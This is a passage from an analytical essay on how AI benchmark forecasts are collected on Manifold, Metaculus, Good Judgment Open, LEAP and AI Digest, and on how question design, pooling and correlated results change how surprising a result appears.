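The April figures come from another mirror copy of Manifold's page. Neither copy has been checked against Manifold's own price history, so the percentiles are provisional. Prices rose between the two dates. Anthropic published its results for Claude Mythos Preview in that period, which may explain the rise, but with only 24 to 28 traders, a few large bets could have had the same effect.

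The result is also provisional, because the question covers all of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in September, at 167. If that is still the record on 31 December, the result will fall in the lower part of both distributions. If a later model reaches 174, the result will be slightly above the middle of the distribution implied by March's prices and exactly in the middle of April's.

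The record was 154 in December 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Another year at that rate would bring it to 168, so a score of 167 would be almost exactly on trend and would not mean that progress had slowed. The traders' median in March was 172, which assumed a rise of 18 points, so a score of 167 would mean they were wrong to expect faster growth.

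Even a small revision of the index would change these percentiles. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, but says it may revisit these anchors. Based on March's prices, adding two points to every score would move Astra's result from the 25th to the 34th percentile.

### A benchmark contest on Good Judgment Open

Good Judgment, the superforecasting company, also runs Good Judgment Open, a public site where anyone can forecast. Its question *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) was about a competition on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles. Forecasters divided their probability among Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and "Another organization". The question ran from 18 July to 4 November 2025, and the correct answer was "Another organization". The final crowd forecast gave it 28%,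 just behind OpenAI at 29%.

The leaderboard suggests that most participants had done worse earlier. For a question with several answers, the Brier score is the sum of the squared errors on all of them. The site ranks people by how far their score is below the median forecaster's, averaged over time, and the leader was 0.889 below. Scores can't be negative, so the median must have averaged at least 0.889, which is worse than the 0.857 from giving each of the seven answers an equal chance. The final crowd forecast scores about 0.65, which is better than both, either because people learned during the autumn or because combining forecasts cancelled some of their errors.

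Only 23 people forecast on the question, compared with an average of 136 for questions in their first six months. The result is also weak evidence of what they expected of AI, because the competition imposed licensing obligations on its winners, which gave companies that sell their models a reason not to enter. A forecaster could correctly believe that OpenAI had the best model for these puzzles and still lose points by not knowing the contest's rules.

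Good Judgment Open's newer question, *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), should give a cleaner test. It covers Humanity's Last Exam and specifies the dashboard that will settle the question, the hour at which the organisers will check it, and a baseline of 38.3% from 2 February.

### What forecasters get for being right

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the site uses proper scoring rules because awarding people the probability they gave to the correct answer would reward exaggeration. Under that system, someone who believes an event is 80% likely would expect 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 points for saying so, and 0.80 for claiming to be certain. Metaculus also awards points for the whole time a forecast stands, so people gain by answering early and updating quickly. A good guess in the last week of December adds very little. Most questions offer only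 points and rankings, though some tournaments have cash prizes.

Manifold users can profit without being right about the final result. A trader who expects a strong model to be released next month can buy shares in a high score range, wait for the price to rise and sell. This helps prices reflect news quickly, but it also means that some trades predict what other traders will do, not the benchmark result. Users get 1,000 mana when they join and can't convert it to cash. They also earn up to 25 mana each day they make a prediction, which encourages some bets from people with no new information.

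Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* contrasts the site with real-money markets such as Kalshi, where traders lose money when they are wrong. That should discourage careless bets and attract people willing to do research. But betting also ties up traders' savings, and a bet that returns a few percent after eleven months may not be worth making, so small errors in the price can last. Cash prizes don't guarantee many traders either. Manifold's cash-prize version of the FrontierMath market drew 14 traders, while the play-money version drew 113 but stayed open much longer.

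The research organisation RAND pays some of the forecasters in its RAND Forecasting Initiative for their time. It recruits these Pro Forecasters from its users based on their accuracy and participation over the past year, and pays each the same monthly rate for ten hours of forecasting. Other users are unpaid, though RAND scores their accuracy too. Because the rate is fixed, Pro Forecasters have no reason to give extreme answers in the hope of winning a prize, and the required hours make it less likely that a question is left with only a few old forecasts. RAND also asks forecasters to write down their reasons, which could help later readers tell whether someone had seen a new benchmark score before answering.

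## How the designs change the surprise that is measured

LEAP, AI Digest and Metaculus would have published different forecasts for FrontierMath even if the same people had used all three with the same information, and the surprise calculated from those forecasts would have differed too. The table compares the main designs. In the row for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the split between superforecasters and experts comes from Hadshar, who described the tournament together with the Forecasting Research Institute.

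| Project | Who answers | Time open | Frozen? | Form of a benchmark forecast | Same people asked again? | Who resolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT | 80 superforecasters, 89 experts | June to October 2022 | Yes, on 31 October 2022 | Percentiles | Over four stages, but not after October 2022 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP | Invited experts, superforecasters and members of the public | Three weeks to a month per wave | Yes, when the wave closes | 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles | About once a year, for recurring questions | Forecasting Research Institute, usually from published scores |
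| AI Digest's surveys | Anyone | Seven weeks for 2025; until 25 January for 2026 | Yes, at closing | Median, with an optional 80% interval in 2025 | No | Eli Lifland |
| Metaculus | Anyone | Often a year or more | No | Full distribution | They can revise at any time | Metaculus |
| Manifold | Anyone | Often a year or more | No | Bets on ranges or thresholds | They can trade at any time | Usually the market's creator |

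Metaculus collects the most detailed forecasts, but readers have to choose which date's forecast to use. Participants can enter a new distribution on the day a model comes out. Those who do will mostly be people who follow AI news, and they may not be typical of those who forecast before the release.

### When a group expects what none of its members do

LEAP's organisers publish medians, but they also calculate a pooled distribution, which averages everyone's probabilities. Murphy and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each expert's three percentiles and then average the curves, using the survey weights. If F₁(x) is the probability that the first expert gives to a score of x or less, F₂(x) is the second expert's, and so on, the pooled probability for n equally weighted experts is

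F(x) = [F₁(x) + F₂(x) + … + Fₙ(x)] / n.

A result's percentile in the pooled distribution is therefore the average of its percentiles in the individual forecasts.

A pooled distribution can be wide because each expert is unsure or because the experts disagree. Its variance (the square of the standard deviation) equals the average variance of the experts' individual distributions plus the variance of their means. Across all the LEAP questions that let experts express a range, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation to individual uncertainty and 51% to disagreement.

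Suppose half of a group expects a benchmark score near 20 and the other half a score near 60, and each person's belief is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. A result of 40 is four standard deviations from everyone's best guess, above the 99.99th percentile for half the forecasters and in the bottom 0.01% for the rest. But it matches the group's average forecast and falls at the 50th percentile of the pooled distribution, so either of those measures can make the result look expected. The pooled distribution gives a score between 35 and 45 only about one chance in 740.

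If everyone had instead given a bell curve centred on 40 with a standard deviation of 20.6, the pooled mean, median and standard deviation would not change, but a score between 35 and 45 would have a 19% chance.

The median is also unstable in a group split like this. With 50 people on each side, the median is 40, halfway between the two middle answers, but it drops to 20 if one more person joins the low side. AI Digest's median of 40% for FrontierMath combined answers from before and after the o3 announcement, a less extreme split of this kind.

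Disagreement accounts for 94% of the variance in the example (400 out of 425), compared with an average of 51% in LEAP. To match LEAP, each person's forecast would need a standard deviation of almost 20 points. A result of 40 would then be about one standard deviation from each person's best guess, and hardly anyone would find it strange. This is mildly reassuring about LEAP, though the share can differ a lot between questions. In the forecasts of how many American work hours generative AI would assist, disagreement made up 35% of the variance for 2025 and 47% for 2030.

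In the 2030 forecasts on that question, whether a result looks surprising also depends on the choice of summary. The middle half of the pooled distribution runs from 7.3% to 34.6%. The middle half of the experts' medians runs from 9% to 30%, and the typical expert's 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%. A reader could fairly call a result of 32% unremarkable because it would fall inside the pooled range, or high because it would exceed at least three-quarters of the experts' medians and the typical expert's 75th percentile.

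Pooling can also hide surprises. Murphy and colleagues warn that averaging well-calibrated forecasts in this way produces a miscalibrated forecast. The average is usually too wide because it adds the forecasters' disagreement to individual ranges that were already wide enough, so results land near its middle more often than they should.

How much forecasts appear to change over time also depends on how they are summarized. When LEAP repeated its question about AI's impact on society, the same experts raised their average forecast by only 0.20 levels. But the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. This second figure can exaggerate how far people moved, because a tiny revision can change someone's most likely level if two levels were almost tied.

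Organisers can avoid most of these problems by publishing each person's outcome percentile, or at least the share of people who gave a result that extreme less than a 5% chance. In the example with scores near 20 and 60, that share would be 100%. AI Digest's count of how many 80% intervals contained the result is a good substitute, and would be zero in the same example.

### Why five benchmarks can count as fewer than two

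Someone who forecasts five benchmarks correctly seems to have passed five tests. But one strong model can raise all five scores at once, so a person who is wrong about that model may be wrong five times. Let r be the correlation between the forecast errors on any two questions, and assume that it is the same for every pair and that all the errors have the same variance. The average of n such errors then varies as much as the average of

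n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Five questions with a correlation of 0.5 carry the weight of 5 / 3, or about 1.7 independent questions.

| Correlation r | Weight of 5 questions | Weight of 20 questions | Most that any number can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Adding more benchmarks soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.5, even a hundred of them weigh less than two independent questions.

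The true correlation between benchmark results is unknown, and it surely differs from pair to pair. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports correlations between people's forecasts, not between results. Answers to most of the survey's questions were positively correlated, meaning that people who expected a high score on one benchmark tended to expect high scores on the others. The survey's leaderboard therefore partly rewards forecasters several times for one general opinion about AI.

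The 2025 results suggest that the correlation was well below 1, because the median forecast was 20 points too low on Cybench and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified. Some errors probably had causes specific to one test, such as the outdated baseline for Cybench.

Epoch AI concluded that forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks in 2025. It is safer to say that they judged one year of progress fairly well, because results on different benchmarks may move together. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80% intervals for five benchmarks, all five would contain the results 33% of the time if the results were independent, and 80% of the time if they always moved together. All five would miss about once in 3,000 tries in the first case and one time in five in the second, so a bad score is also weaker evidence against a forecaster than it looks.

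The same caution applies to claims that forecasters were wrong. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) argues that over the previous 18 months superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. He counts his own March 2025 projections among the underestimates. The agreement among those who underestimated progress is weaker evidence of bias than the number of groups suggests, because they were all forecasting the same 18 months. An unusually good run of new models would have made all their forecasts too low at once.

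The forecasters did underestimate the results, but this is weaker evidence that their forecasts for the next 18 months will also be too low than misses from separate periods would be. There are such misses, since both the Hypermind crowd in 2021 and the XPT's participants in 2022 also underestimated language models.

Questions on other subjects give more independent evidence about general forecasting skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near term accuracy in the existential risk* found that superforecasters and experts both did substantially better than educated members of the public on the 38 XPT questions with known outcomes. Those questions ranged from AI to climate technology, so the comparison could not have depended on one strong language model.

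Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, point out that one event is very weak evidence about a probability, because it either happens or it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, it takes about 84 independent questions to separate it from a forecast of 60% by two standard errors. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.01, it takes about 520, and above 0.012 no number of questions is enough. The researchers generated 1,499 questions on subjects as different as hurricanes, court cases and space launches, partly to keep such correlations low. A panel on AI benchmarks can't vary its subjects this widely, because all its questions depend on progress in AI.

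### What different questions can measure

Most benchmark questions from LEAP and AI Digest ask for the best score by a certain date. The answer depends on how good the next models are, when laboratories release them and how many laboratories compete. Suppose the record is 30 and two forecasters both give a median of 50 for the end of the year. One expects a single release in June that scores 50, while the other expects several releases that each add a few points. If a model scores 50 in June, only the second forecaster will be surprised, even though both recorded the same forecast.

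Forecasters predicting the best score also have to allow for the number of laboratories competing. Suppose each of five laboratories has an independent 16% chance of scoring above 50, and a 50% chance of scoring above 40. The chance that at least one of them scores above 50 is 58%. A forecaster who answers 40 because she expects that score from a typical laboratory will seem to have underestimated AI.

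A benchmark's best score can't fall, so Murphy and colleagues raised any FrontierMath forecast below the 19% baseline to 19%. For the same reason, an early result can rule out many of a question's possible answers. Because GPT-5.2 scored 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, for example, LEAP's question on that benchmark can measure only improvement beyond that score.

Organisers can instead ask when a benchmark will reach a given score. Surprise is then measured in years, and being two years early means the same thing at any point on the scale, whereas a ten-point difference may not. But for several years, the settled questions will make forecasters look too cautious. Suppose a perfectly calibrated panel gives a median date of 2030 for each of ten milestones, and AI has reached three of them by the end of 2028. All three arrived earlier than forecast, and those that will arrive late are still open,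 so someone who counts only the settled questions will conclude that the panel underestimated AI every time.

A date question also needs a rule for events that may never happen. In LEAP's Wave 8, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. On the assumption that they would, the median forecasts were a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. For someone who held all these views, the overall chance would reach 50% only in about 2057, so quoting 2050 without the assumption makes the forecast sound earlier than it was.

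The best way to measure surprise at one release is to ask about the next named model, for example what OpenAI's next flagship will score when Epoch AI first tests it on a particular version of FrontierMath. Other laboratories' releases don't affect the answer, and if the forecasts freeze just before the release, the outcome percentile measures surprise at that model alone. Neither AI Digest's 2025 benchmark questions nor the LEAP questions on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, ForecastBench and METR's time horizon took this form.

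A question that names a model needs rules for what happens if the company cancels it, renames it or releases several versions. The score also doesn't show whether the timing was surprising, since a model can score what people expected but arrive six months early. A second question about the release date would measure that.

The other two forms can show how a release changed expectations if the same people answer just before and just after it. But if the median forecast for the year's best score rises from 50 to 60, part of the increase may come from higher expectations for later models.

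### Recording an update in advance

Organisers can also ask forecasters how a particular result would change their forecasts. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot in which eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up sharply. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI systems had achieved various evaluation results.

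METR measured progress by effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants gave the probability that effective compute would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018, which is about three times the earlier pace.

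| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

When participants assumed that AI would succeed at month-long projects, the gap between the superforecasters and the experts fell from 12 points to 2.5. Assuming above-human scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would have made little difference, because many participants already expected AI to reach them by 2027. The groups still disagreed widely on whether faster progress would lead to extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving in a year. The superforecasters' median forecasts were below 0.5% for all four events, while the experts' were above 18%. Assuming that progress would speed up threefold or even tenfold raised both groups' forecasts but didn't close the gap.

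Probability theory explains why an expected result changes a forecast so little. If A is the acceleration and E is the evaluation result, then

P(A) = P(A given E) × P(E) + P(A given not E) × P(not E).

A superforecaster whose own answers were 8% without the assumption and 18% with it must have given the month-long result at most a 44% chance (8 / 18), because a higher chance would have pushed her overall forecast above 8%. An expert whose answer rose from 20% to 20.5% under the assumption may have been almost certain of the result or may have thought it hardly mattered. To tell these two cases apart, survey designers also have to ask respondents how likely they think the result is.

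METR calls the findings only suggestive. The sample was small, the experts were not representative of the field, and some participants may have understood the acceleration differently. Answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude, so a few more participants could have changed the medians considerably.

The pilot is still useful because it recorded how people intended to update their forecasts. If AI outperforms researchers on month-long projects, METR can ask the same 18 people for new forecasts. Someone who had planned to say 18% but then says 40% may have learned more from the result than she expected, or she may have reacted to other news.

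In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected forecasts before and after a result. They surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work relevant to making viruses. The median forecasts were that 12% of novices with only internet access would complete three core tasks, and 27% of those who also had language models. The actual shares were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. AI helped less than the forecasters expected, so the pattern Todd describes doesn't hold for every measure.

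The forecasters also estimated the risk of a major disease outbreak caused by humans in 2028. Their median was 0.3% if 5% of novices succeeded and 1.3% if half did. Three months after the first survey, 65 of them answered again, knowing the real result, and their median had fallen from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. This small change fits their answers to the hypothetical questions fairly well, but the comparison is rough because some of those questions were about a repeat of the trial with newer models.

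The forecasters' predictions also moved much closer together, but by then they had seen both the result and one another's predictions, and either could have caused the change. A benchmark panel could avoid this ambiguity by collecting the second round of predictions before showing anyone the first.

### The smallest record that would work

A clean measurement of surprise at one release would need only two questions. For the first, forecasters see the current best score and give their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles for a named model's score on a fixed version of one benchmark. The question specifies the evaluator, the tools and the number of attempts. For the second, the same people predict the best score one year ahead, then answer this question again within a week of the result. The organisers date every answer, set aside any first forecast made after the score became known,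 and publish the individual answers anonymously. Someone who did not take part settles the questions.

Companies often give little notice of a release, so the organisers would have to update the forecasts regularly. If they asked every month and releases came at random times, the latest forecast would be about two weeks old on average when a score appeared. If they asked every year, it would be about six months old.

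LEAP's fees work out at about $30 per question for each expert. At that rate, thirty experts answering two questions a month would cost $21,600 a year, and repeating one question after each of four major releases would add $3,600. Prizes, recruitment and staff would cost extra, and $60 a month may be too little to persuade some experts to take part. Thirty people is a small panel, but if they were a random sample of a larger group, that group's median would lie between their tenth-lowest and tenth-highest answers about 96% of the time.

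Settling the questions takes little time if nothing goes wrong. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, a person who used AI assistance and checked its output took an average of 13 minutes per question. They also report that Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions. At that rate, a 12-question panel has a 63% chance of having at least one question annulled. The risk is probably higher for questions about benchmarks, because benchmarks often change.

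Keeping experts answering is harder. Of the 399 experts and superforecasters who completed at least one of LEAP's first three surveys, only about two-thirds (264) answered both Wave 1 and Wave 8. Some groups also drop out faster than others. Between Waves 2 and 3, the number of policy experts who responded fell by 7.2%, compared with 1.7% for economists. Extra surveys after major releases would add to the burden, probably when people who work on AI are busiest. To reduce this burden, the organisers could recruit 90 experts and survey a different 30 each month, but they would have to survey the same 30 again after a release.

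AI forecasters may be a cheaper way to fill the gaps. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and claims that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute claims only that they are probably equal, on its own benchmark. An AI system could make a new forecast every day, so one would always exist from the day before a release. These forecasts would help show whether the available evidence pointed to the result, but not whether it surprised experts. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Institute tested them about a year earlier.

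Old forecasts are a problem on any question that stays open for long. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of ten AI risk questions based on an earlier study with 21 AI experts, runs until July 2100. Under the site's default rule, a forecast on a question open for that whole period would take more than seven years to expire.

Benchmarks become outdated quickly, and forecasts about a replacement can't simply continue the old series. For a few months before scores on the old benchmark reach the maximum, the organisers could ask the experts about both benchmarks, to see whether the same model's results surprise them equally on each. The experts would have twice as many questions to answer during that time.
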